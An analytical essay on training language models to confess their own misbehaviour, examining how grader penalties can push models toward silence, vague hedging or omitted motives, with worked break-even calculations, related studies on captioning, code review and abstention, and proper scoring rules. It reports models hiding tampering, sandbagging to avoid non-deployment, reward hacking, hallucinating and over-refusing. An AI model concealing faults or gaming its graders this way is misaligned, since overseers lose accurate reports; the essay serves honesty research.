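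The experiment also measured only whether the confession admitted that the word counts were wrong. "The first sentence does not appear to have 12 words" counts as an admission, and so would "the first sentence has 11 words and the second has 20". A model could have moved from the second style to the first without changing the reported accuracy. The task also leaves little room for coarse descriptions, since marking the objective as failed already identifies the kind of fault.

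### When silence earns more than an honest explanation

A reader of Barak and colleagues' post objected that some faults are hard to explain as well as hard to find. Suppose a model has subtly tampered with a measurement. If the model says nothing, the grader has a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the model explains the tampering, there is a 5% chance that the grader fails to understand and marks the explanation as inaccurate or ambiguous. The model then does best by reporting a few small issues and leaving out the tampering.

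If the penalty is *m* for an omission and *c* for an explanation that the grader rejects, the expected penalty is 0.001*m* for silence and 0.05*c* for honesty. When *m* and *c* are equal, the expected penalty for honesty is 50 times as large. The reader made up these rates for illustration, but the argument holds as long as the grader wrongly rejects honest explanations more often than it detects omissions. The graders of medical notes discussed earlier missed most omissions.

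Barak answered that the team was looking at ways to make the judge more powerful, such as giving it more computation than the model it grades. He also mentioned the heavy penalty for leaving out tampering, and added that a model can raise an issue, such as a hard case under a safety policy, without knowing how to resolve it.

A stronger judge addresses the objection most directly because it could change both rates. If it detected 5% of the tampering and misclassified only 2% of the explanations, the expected penalty would be 0.02*c* for honesty and 0.05*m* for silence, so honesty would have the lower expected penalty when *c* and *m* are equal. Neither Barak nor OpenAI has published these rates for subtle tampering.

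With the reader's numbers, the heavy penalty alone would have to be more than 50 times *c*. False alarms raise the required penalty further. If the grader wrongly reported missing tampering in 0.1% of complete confessions, it would penalize honest and silent models equally often, and no penalty for omissions would be large enough.

A heavy penalty for omissions can also push a silent model toward hedging. Instead of explaining the tampering, the model might write "the score may partly reflect quirks of the test set-up". This gives the grader little to misunderstand, so the model avoids the 5% risk. If the grader counts the sentence as raising the issue, the model also avoids the omission penalty, however large it is. Barak's rule that a model should raise an issue even when it can't resolve it suits a real policy dilemma, but for tampering the grader would also have to require the model to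 describe what it did.

The same reader argued more broadly that when a confession presents something harmless as the worst thing in the record, it is as hard to check as the original answer, because the grader has to rule out everything worse. Barak replied that a model could learn to make such claims if it always knew what it could get away with, but that otherwise coming clean is safer because the model can give evidence. This doesn't fully answer the objection. In the tampering example, silence succeeds 99.9% of the time and honesty 95%, so a model doesn't need perfect foresight to do better by staying silent.

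Another reader suggested planting opportunities to cheat in the training tasks, so that the developers know what an honest confession should contain. The grader could then detect whenever a confession omits the planted fault. The first reader agreed that this might work for current models, but pointed out that the approach relies on honesty carrying over to faults that nobody planted. A model might also recognise the planted cases and behave differently in them.

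### How often models confess

OpenAI evaluated its trained model on tasks designed to bring out bad behaviour. It reported an average chance of 4.4% across these evaluations that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of 12 evaluations. It also breaks down the results for the five evaluations of hallucination, in which a model states untrue or made-up things.

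| What happened | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The model did not hallucinate and did not confess | 42.2% |
| The model hallucinated and admitted it | 39.2% |
| The model did not hallucinate but said that it had | 11% |
| The model hallucinated and did not admit it | 2.9% |

These figures add up to 95.3%, and the summary does not explain the other 4.7%. OpenAI's posts on confessions give neither the 11% nor the 2.9%. The 4.4% average is compatible with 2.9% on one group of tasks, but it covers other kinds of misbehaviour and gives no support for the 11%.

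Taken at face value, the figures mean that the model failed to admit about 7% of its hallucinations (2.9 out of 42.1) and falsely confessed in about 21% of the runs where it had not hallucinated (11 out of 53.2). Even if the missing 4.7% of runs were all unadmitted hallucinations, the model would have failed to admit about 16% of its hallucinations, which is still below the false confession rate.

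A model that had learned to avoid false admissions above all else would probably show the opposite pattern. The figures are therefore consistent with a grader that does not penalize false admissions especially heavily, but they aren't enough to establish how the grader worked. OpenAI attributes most confession errors to honest confusion, and a model may have difficulty distinguishing true from false statements it wrote from memory.

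A designer who saw a 21% rate of false confessions might want to raise the penalty for them, and this could easily introduce an asymmetric penalty into a grader that started without one. About 78% of the hallucination admissions were true (39.2 out of 50.2). Suppose that a grader gives 1 for each true admission and 0.6 for a hedge, as in the earlier examples. A penalty above about 0.83 for a false admission would then make hedging the better choice for an admission of average reliability. False confessions would probably decline, but true, specific ones might too.

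In most of the original research's evaluations, a hedge could count as a confession. Wu explained that a judge model read each confession and answered a question along the lines of "does this report suggest that the model did X?", where X was the bad behaviour the task was meant to bring out. The researchers worded it this way to avoid giving credit for admitting something else, such as when a model deliberately failed a test but confessed to using the wrong tone. The judge could still reasonably answer yes to a hedge like "I may have made up some of these references", because it suggests that the model made up references.

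If a model added this sentence to every confession, its rate of missed faults would fall to zero. The only warning would be a rise in false admissions, which researchers would see only if they also checked the runs in which nothing had gone wrong. Wu reported that false admissions rose slightly on certain evaluations, and suggested that longer confessions might contain more sentences that a judge could take as an admission.

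### Fewer admissions worded as doubts

The best published evidence about hedging comes from Barak and colleagues, who in January 2026 added a comparison of confessions before and after training, using a newer and somewhat improved training run. For each evaluation, a judge model received a definition of the bad behaviour and sorted the confessions into the five groups described earlier. One group is for expressions of uncertainty, so the comparison would have shown a rise in doubtful wording.

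Confession training made models more specific. In runs with bad behaviour, trained models more often named an objective and explained that the behaviour had made them fail it, and less often said they were unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. Barak and colleagues describe this as the most significant difference. There was little change in runs without bad behaviour, so it is unlikely that the models had simply become more willing to admit to anything.

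So training with OpenAI's grader did not, on average, teach the model to write "may have" about its faults. The break-even calculation would predict this for a grader that accepts most true admissions and does not penalize false ones too heavily. The model could also have learned to check its work more carefully and so had fewer doubts. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations, because it used one kind of grader and did not measure penalties or acceptance rates.

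The comparison is less informative about coarse descriptions. The judge can put a coarse description in the best group, alongside a confession that cites the exact line of code. But if the judge doesn't recognise the bad behaviour in the description, it groups the confession with those that omit the behaviour. A move toward coarse descriptions could therefore look like an improvement, concealment or no change.

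In a discussion of the original results, Barak wrote that the trained confessions seemed "better and more precise". His impression is informal but deserves some weight because he had read many of them. The researchers have not published a count of the details in confessions before and after training.

#### The missing reason in sandbagging

Most evaluations showed the improvement, but confessions appeared to get worse in one that tested for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model had to answer test questions after learning that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, a smaller share of its confessions about sandbagging reached the best group. Barak and colleagues read the confessions that the judge had counted as failures and found that most were borderline. In these, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done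 so to stay below the threshold.

An admission of this kind is useful, but it omits that the model could have answered correctly, which is what makes the behaviour dangerous. A developer who reads "several of the submitted answers are incorrect" may conclude that the model is bad at the subject.

The earlier formula for single details suggests one possible explanation. A grader can check whether an answer is wrong, but it has few ways to confirm why the model gave it. Suppose the grader accepts a true statement of motive 60% of the time and notices a missing one 5% of the time. With equal penalties and no bonus, stating the motive raises the model's expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 95%, so the model gets a higher expected reward by leaving it out. These rates are invented, and nobody has tested this explanation.

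The definition of the bad behaviour may explain part of the result. Barak noted that the categories sometimes depend on whether the definition covers only answering few questions correctly or also doing so to avoid the consequence of a high score. Wu said that in the original evaluations, the judge for the sandbagging task looked for "answered problems incorrectly". Under that definition, the borderline confessions would be complete admissions. A designer would therefore need to score the act and the motive separately to find out whether training has removed the motive from confessions.

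If the judge used the same definition before and after training, a different definition would not by itself explain why the scores fell. There is also independent evidence of the motive in this kind of task, because the model's behaviour changed when researchers removed the threat from the prompt. The decline made one reader worry that confession training might help with reward hacking while making models less likely to reveal other kinds of misalignment. Barak agreed that the result needed more study and said the team planned to do this before deploying confessions.

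### Whether there was dishonesty to remove

Marks raised a more basic doubt about how much dishonesty confession training could have removed in the original results, since GPT-5 Thinking already confessed well without it. OpenAI had analyzed the trained model's failed confessions and found confusion and ambiguity, but no intentional omissions. After Marks asked for the same analysis of the untrained model, the researchers reported finding no intentional omissions there either.

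He first suspected that the model had merely learned what the training grader rewarded. He withdrew this after Wu explained that the evaluations used different tasks and a different judge prompt. He then thought that training had made confessions more thorough, or had improved them in some other ordinary way, without necessarily making the model more honest. Wu thought this might be true but would not rule out that the model had also become more honest.

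How thoroughly a model checks its work can affect how specific its confession is, separately from how honest it is. A model that rereads its code before confessing can name line 14, while one that relies on a general impression may only be able to write "some shortcuts", though both may be equally honest. If trained models became less vague because they checked more, the results can't show how they would behave under a grader that rewards vagueness. OpenAI's evaluations put pressure on the model to misbehave in its main answer, but no deliberate pressure on it to be evasive in the confession.

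Marks suggested testing confession training on models that give dishonest confessions before the training. His own group had already done something similar. They trained models to report honestly on their own deceptive answers, then tested them in five unfamiliar settings, including three where the models had previously learned to lie. The average rate of honest answers rose from 27% to 52%. Another team found that training on honest self-reports had almost no effect on later evaluations when the model had not first learned to lie, because its reports were already honest. A similar test for vagueness would start with a model that hedges even though it knows the details, and check whether confession training makes it specific.

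His group also tried to create a special section of the response where the model would always be honest. This did no better than training the model to be honest in general and then asking it to use the section. OpenAI's separate confession reward relies on a similar idea, although Barak thought its results gave some reason for optimism.

### A small replication with exact labels

An independent researcher repeated the word-count experiment with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, which had to write five sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. A still smaller model judged the main answers, while a program counted the words and rewarded confessions that agreed with the count. OpenAI had used the same weak judge for both answers and confessions, so the replication can't confirm that a weak judge is good enough to train honest confessions. It shows the effect of training with a confession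 grader that makes hardly any mistakes.

The model complied exactly with the task in only 3–10% of answers at each stage of training. Its confessions became more truthful over 100 training steps, both in the verdict on each sentence and in the overall grade. The trick with the bracketed numbers had emerged during training at OpenAI but did not emerge here, so the researcher told the model to put a word count after each sentence. The model wrote the requested number, whatever the actual length, in 95% of answers before training and 81% afterwards. With 64 answers tested at each stage, the 81% figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

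This experiment comes closer than OpenAI's to measuring detail. The model had to give a separate verdict for each sentence, so it could not earn full marks by admitting that "some sentences" had the wrong length. But the format, rather than the model, supplied this precision. The model could also mark a sentence as partly compliant, which leaves some room for vagueness unless the program scores that verdict strictly.

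Many of the remaining errors seemed to come from a failure to check. When the researcher told models without confession training to number every word before confessing, most of the incorrect confessions disappeared. Larger models counted this way more often without being told. Mild pressure to look compliant, such as a statement that the reviewer liked confident answers, did not make the confessions less honest, but when the model was explicitly told to claim full compliance, it confessed honestly to only about 3% of its failures, at every stage of training.

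### Which measurements would detect vagueness

The following table compares the effect that two kinds of hedging would have on each measurement, supposing that training had made them more common.

| Measurement | Effect of more "I may have" | Effect of more "some shortcuts" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's confession rates | Little or none, since the judge looks for a suggestion of the fault | Lower if the judge doesn't recognise the fault, otherwise none |
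| Weak-judge experiment on word counts | None while the model still marks the objective as failed | None while the model still marks the objective as failed |
| Before-and-after comparison in five groups | More confessions in the "unsure" group | Unclear, since a coarse description can go in several groups |
| Replication with a verdict on each sentence | None while the verdicts stay correct | Little, because the format requires a verdict on each sentence |

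Only the before-and-after comparison reliably separates doubtful wording from a plain admission. None of the comparisons measures how much detail a confession contains when the format doesn't require it.

Barak and colleagues ran another test that comes closer to measuring how informative a confession is. They gave a monitor, a model that looks for signs of particular behaviour, the confession, the chain of thought or both, and had it detect such things as whether a hint had influenced the answer. Confessions improved the monitor's performance in some cases, but in many it did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. Barak and colleagues did not find this surprising, because a confession reports wrongdoing and following a hint is often not wrong.

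A designer could adapt the idea to planted faults by giving a second model the postage agent's code and confession and asking it to find the fault. If the second model succeeds no more often than it does with the code alone, the confession is too vague to be useful, even if a judge counts it as an admission. Running this test on confessions from before and after training, for the same faulty files, would show whether the training had made them more specific.

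## What heavier penalties for false claims have done to detail in training

The closest evidence on how penalties affect detail comes from models trained to describe images, review code or answer questions. Heavier penalties for false claims usually led these models to make fewer of them, but also to leave out more true details or decline to answer more often. Hardly any of the experiments measured hedged wording, so they are better evidence about omission than about phrases like "may have".

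### An image-captioning experiment that counts both kinds of error

A model that writes long image captions has a choice much like the postage agent's. It can say that there are seven chairs outside a café and risk being wrong, write "some chairs", or leave the chairs out. *ClaimDiff-RL* counts false claims and missing facts separately and varies the penalty for each.

The researchers started with Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, a model that reads both images and text. They first trained it to imitate captions that Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Preview had written for 2 million images, then ran reinforcement learning on 10,000 of those images. For each image, the model wrote eight captions, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the eight. They repeated this with four different rewards, keeping the images, the starting model and other settings the same. Gemini judged the captions each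 time.

Two of the rewards use the list of differences described earlier, with a caption by Gemini as the reference. The judge gives each error a severity of 3 for a false claim, 2 for a missing or incomplete detail, or 1 for a fault of style, and the designer chooses a weight for each severity. Let *A* be the total weight of the errors in the new caption, *B* the total for the reference caption, *D* the number of differences, and *W* the largest of the weights. The relative reward is

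½ − ½(*A* − *B*)/(*WD*),

with the fraction kept between −1 and 1. A correct detail that the reference lacks counts as an omission by the reference, so adding one raises the reward. The actor-only reward, 1 − *A*/(*WD*), ignores the reference's errors and usually gives less credit for extra detail.

For the other two rewards, the judge gives the whole caption a single score from 0 to 10. In one version it sees the reference caption, and in the other only the image.

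The test used another 160 images with human-written captions. The judge counted a claim as false if the image contradicted it, and a fact as missing if the human caption included it and the model's did not. Correct extra details did not count against the model. A model that became more accurate only by saying less would therefore have a higher count of missing facts.

### Three sets of weights

The researchers trained the model under the relative reward with three sets of weights. The table lists each set in the order style, omission, false claim.

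| Weights | Cost of an omission as a share of the cost of a false claim | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 0.78 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 0.75 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Between the first row and the last, false claims fell by 0.86 per caption and missing facts rose by 0.43, so the model left out one more fact for every two false claims it stopped making. Someone who wants a reliable photo caption might accept that trade-off, but in a confession the missing fact could be the fault the model was meant to report.

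The second column shows that the heavier weights worked by reducing the penalty for omissions. Because the reward is divided by the largest weight, a false claim lowers it by 1/(2*D*) under all three settings, while the penalty for an omission shrinks as the weight on false claims rises. The same thing happens in any grader whose scores have a fixed range. A designer who tells a confession grader to be stricter about false admissions, but keeps its scores between 0 and 1, is probably also making it more lenient about omissions.

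The earlier formula for single details correctly predicts the direction of the change but not its size. If the judge notices every omission, the break-even probability rises from 0.50 to 0.56 and then only to 0.57, so nearly all of the effect should have come in the first step. Instead, missing facts rose by 0.27 in the first step and 0.16 in the second. Chance may explain part of the second increase. If the counts vary like independent random events, the second increase is only about one and a half times its standard error, while the first is about three times its standard error. Differences between training runs add further uncertainty, since there is only one result for each setting.

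The heaviest weights were not clearly the best even for overall accuracy. On 3,000 other images, the researchers counted how many more errors the model's captions contained than Gemini's. The excess was 0.92 with equal weights, 0.52 with the middle setting and 0.86 with the heaviest. The researchers chose the middle setting as their default.

This comparison measured omission, not hedged wording. The researchers had switched off a separate deduction for hedging phrases, but the judge's instructions still treated a hedge as an error when the image was clear. If a caption called a plainly red object "possibly red", the suggested label was a false claim about colour, which would normally have the highest severity. The model therefore had more to gain by leaving the colour out than by hedging. A confession grader that gives credit for "may have" would make hedging more attractive than it was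 here. The researchers reported the frequency of hedging phrases for only the middle weights, so the experiment can't show whether heavier weights made them more common.

### Graders that give a single score

The single-score judges had instructions to "Penalize hallucination more than omission", to penalize strategic hedging when the image was clear, and not to reward length by itself. A designer worried about hedged confessions might well write a similar prompt.

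Under these judges, the model's reward rose quickly while its captions became much shorter. The captions made far fewer false claims but left out more facts. Both the shortening and the omissions were greater when the judge had no reference caption. The instruction about hedging did not stop the model from becoming less informative, because the model could still leave facts out.

A public benchmark gives some idea of which details were lost. The F1 scores below fall when a model states a detail wrongly or leaves it out.

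| Type of detail | Before reinforcement learning | Single score, with reference | Single score, without reference | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 44.1 | 37.0 | 31.1 | 49.8 |
| Kind of object | 81.2 | 79.8 | 74.8 | 82.8 |
| Scene | 79.0 | 78.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |
| Style | 88.6 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 88.1 |
| Average of all nine types | 69.5 | 67.9 | 65.8 | 71.5 |

Training with single-score judges lowered performance most on counts, which were already hardest for the model, and barely affected general impressions of scene and style. The models more likely left counts out than got them wrong, since they made fewer false claims overall. A confession could change in the same way, keeping "I did not meet this objective" but omitting the line number.

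These runs do not show that the instruction about hallucination caused the loss, because the researchers did not train with a single-score judge that lacked this instruction. The instruction not to reward length may have contributed. The relative reward also penalized false claims more than omissions, yet its captions scored higher than before on counts. Unlike the single scores, it made the judge list each omission and gave credit for correct extra details, but the experiment can't separate the effects of these two features.

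### Why omissions are harder to grade

A judge can check a false claim by comparing it with the image. To find a missing fact, it has to work out what the caption should have said and decide whether the fact was important enough to include, so two careful judges could reasonably list different omissions.

When the two judges, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had the human caption as a reference, they agreed less about missing facts (a correlation of 0.334) than about false claims (0.537). Without the reference, the correlations fell to 0.284 for missing facts and 0.377 for false claims. Part of the lower agreement about missing facts may be statistical, because captions had fewer of them and low counts leave less variation for two judges to agree about.

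Agreement was also lower on captions the model wrote after reinforcement learning. For false claims, the correlation with a reference fell from 0.651 to about 0.46. *ClaimDiff-RL* attributes this to the remaining errors being subtler. A confession grader may likewise become less reliable as the model improves, so its detection rate at the start of training could overstate its later rate.

Removing the reference also lowered Gemini's count of missing facts by 45%, from 0.80 per caption to 0.44, and its count of false claims by 36%, from 1.52 to 0.97. If the counts made with the reference were right, removing it reduces the effective penalty for both errors, but more for omissions. With equal written penalties, an omission would lower the reward by about 86% as much as a false claim, on average.

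The two prompts also differed in other ways, which may explain part of the fall. When the judge had a human reference caption, it could count anything the caption mentioned, but without one it had to write a short checklist of important facts and ignore minor background details.

The 87% agreement between human experts and Gemini supports the labels Gemini produced, but it doesn't measure how many omissions Gemini missed. Gemini also wrote the reference captions for training, did the grading during training and counted the errors in the test, so the model may have learned to avoid the errors that Gemini detects. The human-written test captions reduce this problem but don't remove it.

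During training, Gemini had a second caption that suggested what to look for. Most confession graders have nothing equivalent, so the same weights could lead models to omit more from confessions than they did from captions.

### Invented bugs and missed bugs

A model that reviews code can invent a bug, which is like a false admission, or miss one, which is like an omission. The main difference from a confession is that the reviewer usually reports on somebody else's work and does not know in advance where the fault is.

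In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write such reviews. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then rated each review of the code on whether it caught the bug, how comprehensive it was, and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. CriticGPT's reward was a prediction of the contractors' overall rating, and the contractors were told to favour reviews that were accurate, comprehensive and concise.

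Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT more cautious, so its claims were right more often but it found fewer bugs. When reviewing ordinary ChatGPT answers, it could find fewer of the bugs people had already noticed than ChatGPT did. But ChatGPT had received more training, and CriticGPT was both more accurate and more comprehensive than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount. Training can therefore improve both a reviewer's accuracy and its coverage, while still making it more selective than a less accurate model.

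McAleese and colleagues could also change the balance between comprehensiveness and false claims without retraining. They generated 28 candidate reviews for each piece of code and chose among them by adding a bonus for each passage a review commented on. A larger bonus led to more comprehensive reviews but also more false claims. They did not know which balance was best for the people using the reviews.

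The contractors agreed with one another more when they had a description of the bug to compare with, much as the caption judges did when they had a reference. The study counted invented and missed bugs but did not measure hedged wording. It also never varied the penalty for invented bugs in isolation, so it shows that the trade-off exists but not how strongly a penalty would affect it.

OpenAI's later code reviewer favours accuracy by design. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, say that they accepted "modestly reduced recall" because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They want each comment to be worth more than it costs. If a correct comment saves *S*, checking any comment costs *V*, and a false alarm does further damage *F*, then a comment with probability *p* of being correct is worth making when

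*p* > (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*).

This threshold has the same form as the break-even point for a whole admission, with the effort of checking in place of the reward for hedging. If *S* is 10 and *V* is 1, raising *F* from 2 to 20 moves the threshold from 0.25 to 0.70. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reports that experienced engineers rated the specially trained model's comments as less likely to be incorrect or unimportant.

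A high threshold suits a tool that interrupts developers, who can also look for bugs in other ways. A confession is often the only convenient source of information about what the model did, so silence does more harm. Trębacz and colleagues use a different balance for the automated checks that train their code-writing models. Those checks aim to catch as many mistakes as possible and can be over-sensitive. The researchers warn that a single checker for both purposes might fail at both. A designer who copied the deployed reviewer's standard into a confession reward would also copy an asymmetric penalty.

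Removing the pressure for accuracy can instead make models more likely to "fix" bugs that don't exist. *PreciseCoder* (2026) measured how often models trained to fix bugs left correct programs unchanged. Training that rewarded only passing tests lowered this rate from 30.6% to 19.3% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 31.1% to 26.9% for one with 27 billion. A reward that favoured precise edits raised the rates to 48.0% and 45.8%, although the training data contained no correct programs. The study measured changes to code, so it cannot show whether the models would have described imaginary bugs vaguely or specifically.

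The mix of training examples matters as well as the penalty. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), a model learning to check mathematical solutions from unbalanced data soon called nearly all of them wrong. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this. Similarly, if nearly every run in confession training contains a fault, the model could learn to admit to one every time.

### When a safe answer always earns something

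Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) come closest to testing the break-even itself in *Honesty Is a Race*. They gave models short Python programs, half of them correct and half with a single planted bug. The model could call a program correct and receive a reward *b* without any check. Or it could call the program buggy and name an input that would make it fail, receiving a reward *r* if a check confirmed the failure and nothing otherwise.

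Answering "correct" is like making a hedged confession because the grader never rejects it, while claiming a bug is like making a specific admission. If the check confirms a share *p* of the model's claims about buggy programs, reporting the bug earns more reward than answering "correct" when *pr* > *b*. This is the earlier break-even condition with no penalty for a rejected admission.

Bottman and Oblomkov measured *p* before training and then trained two small code models with different rewards. Both models almost completely stopped reporting bugs when *pr* was 0.95 times *b*, but continued when it was twice *b*. The researchers ran similar tests on logic puzzles and school mathematics, and no run with *pr* above *b* in any setting ended with the model abandoning the riskier answer.

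The break-even mispredicted some runs just below it, because a model can get better at supporting its claims during training. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov trained pairs of models on logic puzzles. One model in each pair received the larger reward only if a program confirmed its answer. The other received it at random, with the same average reward at the start. In nine pairs below the break-even, five of the models whose answers were checked kept giving the honest answer, while all nine of the randomly rewarded models stopped. A grader that reliably recognises good evidence can therefore preserve specific admissions when hedging has only a slight advantage.

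Training runs just above the break-even point sometimes got worse before they improved. On code, when *pr* was 1.25 times *b*, the models' reports of bugs fell nearly to zero and were still recovering when training ended. Training on correct programs taught the models to answer "correct", and they started giving that answer for buggy programs too. Confession training could have the same problem, since training on attempts without faults teaches the model not to admit to any. A designer who stopped training early might wrongly conclude that the reward favoured silence.

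The order of training also mattered. On the harder logic puzzles, models first trained with a generous reward for honest answers still gave honest answers at least 67% of the time after the reward was lowered. Models trained with the lower reward from the start fell to giving them between 4% and 15% of the time, and recovered to at most 47%. This supports the earlier explanation that one of Mohamadi and colleagues' models abstained on everything because it stopped attempting answers before they had improved. A heavy penalty for false admissions may therefore do less harm if the designer introduces it after the model has learned to make accurate ones.

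The models that stopped giving honest answers still encoded the correct ones internally. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to one model's internal activity on the easier puzzles to distinguish the two possible answers. After the model's honesty collapsed, the classifier still ranked a random pair of puzzles correctly 92% to 99% of the time. A model that hedges because of its reward might likewise retain the detail it leaves out.

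The comparison with confessions has limits. A model that calls a buggy program correct is making a false statement, whereas a hedge can be true. The models also chose between two fixed verdicts, so the experiment measured what they reported, not how they worded it. A confessing model can be vague in many ways, and the grader may reward each differently.

### Declining to answer

Studies of question answering measure a clearer kind of retreat by counting how often a model says "I don't know". In *TruthRL* (2025), training without a penalty for wrong answers reduced abstention to almost nothing, while a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer kept it at a meaningful level. Under this reward, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 0.5, and *TIAR* (2026) points out that this threshold stays the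 same however hard the questions are.

The same reward had a much stronger effect in *KARL* (2026), where models answering short factual questions quickly began abstaining more and often ended up declining every question. *KARL* traces this to groups of responses in which no answer was correct. In such a group, abstaining always scores above the average and answering below it, so each group pushes the model to abstain.

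Once every response abstains, they all get the same score, so training has no differences in score to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this kind of collapse. A model that has learned to hedge in every confession would have a similar problem, although training could still change the wording of its hedges if some scored better than others.

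Bottman and Oblomkov's model began by answering about 70% of school mathematics problems correctly. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, the break-even penalty for a wrong answer was therefore about 2.3. The model kept answering in one run with a penalty above that, roughly 3, but largely stopped in two runs with a penalty of roughly 9. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that the model improved quickly enough to keep answering under the smaller penalty, but they did not test this with random rewards as they had on the logic puzzles.

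All of these studies measured refusal, but designers can also penalize unnecessary refusals. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Without a penalty for refusing answerable questions, the model refused many of them, and its accuracy on them fell sharply. Adding the penalty reduced the problem. A penalty of 1 worked better than 0.5, and the model still did well on the unanswerable questions.

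That remedy depended on knowing which questions had answers. To penalize unnecessary hedging the same way, a confession grader would need to know whether the postage agent could have named line 14 instead of writing "some shortcuts".

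## How to score stated confidence, and why that alone does not stop vagueness

A grader can't tell whether "may have" reflects real doubt, but it can ask the model for a probability. The postage agent would then write "I hard-coded test 5: 95%", and its reward would depend on that number and what the grader finds. Under a proper scoring rule, the model gets the highest average reward by stating its actual estimate. This removes the incentive for doubtful wording, even if the designer wants to penalize false admissions more than omissions. But the model can still choose a vaguer statement and give it a high probability.

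### Why the Brier reward favours an honest number

Let *q* be the probability that the model states, and let *a* be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. (In the break-even calculations above, *a* was the share of true admissions that the grader accepts.) The Brier reward, named after Glenn Brier's 1950 article on weather forecasts, is

1 − (*q* − *a*)².

A true statement at 95% earns 0.9975, and a false one at 95% earns 0.0975. If the model believes that the statement is true with probability *p*, its expected reward is

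*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on *q*. It is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the honest number, *p*, gives the highest average reward. A rule is proper if no other number gives a higher average reward than the honest one. The Brier reward is strictly proper, which means every other number gives a lower average reward.

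A model that is 70% sure has an expected reward of 0.79 if it states 70%, 0.75 if it states 50%, and 0.70 if it claims to be certain. The squaring is essential because if the reward were 1 minus the plain distance between *q* and *a*, the same model's expected reward would be 0.58 for stating 70% and 0.70 for claiming certainty. Training would then teach it to overstate its confidence.

The log score, another strictly proper rule, gives ln *q* for a true statement and ln(1 − *q*) for a false one. It differs from the Brier reward mainly at extreme confidence. A false statement scores −4.6 at 99% confidence and −6.9 at 99.9%, and the score falls without limit as *q* approaches 1, whereas the Brier reward never falls below 0.

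Either rule lowers the expected reward for an unfaithful hedge. If the postage agent is 95% sure that it hard-coded test 5, it expects a Brier reward of 0.95 for saying so and 0.75 for claiming to be only 50% sure.

When the grader makes mistakes, a model maximizes its expected score by stating the chance that the grader will mark its statement as true. If the grader accepts 90% of true admissions and 10% of false ones, a model that is certain its admission is true does best by stating 90%. A designer who has measured those two rates can recover the model's confidence in the admission itself by subtracting 0.1 from the stated number and dividing by 0.8, so a stated 70% corresponds to 75% confidence. This correction is an advantage over the accept-or-reject rewards discussed earlier, where an unreliable grader could make a well-informed model hedge.

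The model should state a single number, even when it is unsure of its estimate, because several researchers have proved that no fixed scoring rule can be strictly proper for ranges such as "between 50% and 90%". Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, trace these results to indecision. One report may have the higher expected score if the true chance is 50% and another if it is 90%, so a forecaster whose belief covers both chances cannot rank the two reports.

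Singh and colleagues address the problem by having the person who will use the forecast tell the forecaster how they will resolve a range, for instance by averaging it or by planning for the worst case. If that person announces only the probability of choosing each method, a randomized scoring rule can be strictly proper for ranges. Adding this to a confession grader would be complicated, and "between 10% and 90%" is hardly more useful to a reader than "may have".

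### Making false admissions cost more

An asymmetric rule can still be proper. For example, a reader might investigate an admission only if its stated probability is above some threshold *t*. The grader deducts *t* if the reader investigates and finds nothing, and 1 − *t* if the reader ignores an admission that was true. If the model's belief that the admission is true is *p*, its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*t* for stating a number above the threshold and *p*(1 − *t*) for stating one at or below it. The first loss is smaller exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so stating *p* honestly always minimizes the expected loss.

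This holds for every threshold, so it also holds for any weighted sum of them. If the weight at threshold *t* is *w*(*t*), a true statement loses the total of (1 − *t*)*w*(*t*) over all thresholds from *q* to 1, and a false one loses the total of *t* *w*(*t*) from 0 to *q*:

- **true:** ∫ from *q* to 1 of (1 − *t*)*w*(*t*) d*t*
- **false:** ∫ from 0 to *q* of *t* *w*(*t*) d*t*

Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule*, explain that every proper rule for yes-or-no events has this form, with a weight that is never negative. Equal weights give half the Brier penalty. The Beta family uses the weight

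*w*(*t*) = *t*^(α − 1) (1 − *t*)^(β − 1).

The Brier penalty corresponds to α = β = 1 and the log score to α = β = 0. When α and β are positive, the largest penalty for a false statement is α/β times the largest penalty for a true one. A designer who wants to penalize a confident false admission twice as heavily as a confident denial of a real fault can set α = 2 and β = 1. Multiplying both penalties by 3 makes the largest possible deduction 1 and gives deductions of *q*³ for a false statement and ½ − 1.5*q*² + *q*³ for a true one.

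| Stated probability | Deduction if true | Deduction if false | Average for a model that is 70% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 70% | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Reporting confidence honestly gives the lowest average deduction, even though the two kinds of error carry different penalties. An asymmetric penalty is therefore compatible with honest reporting.

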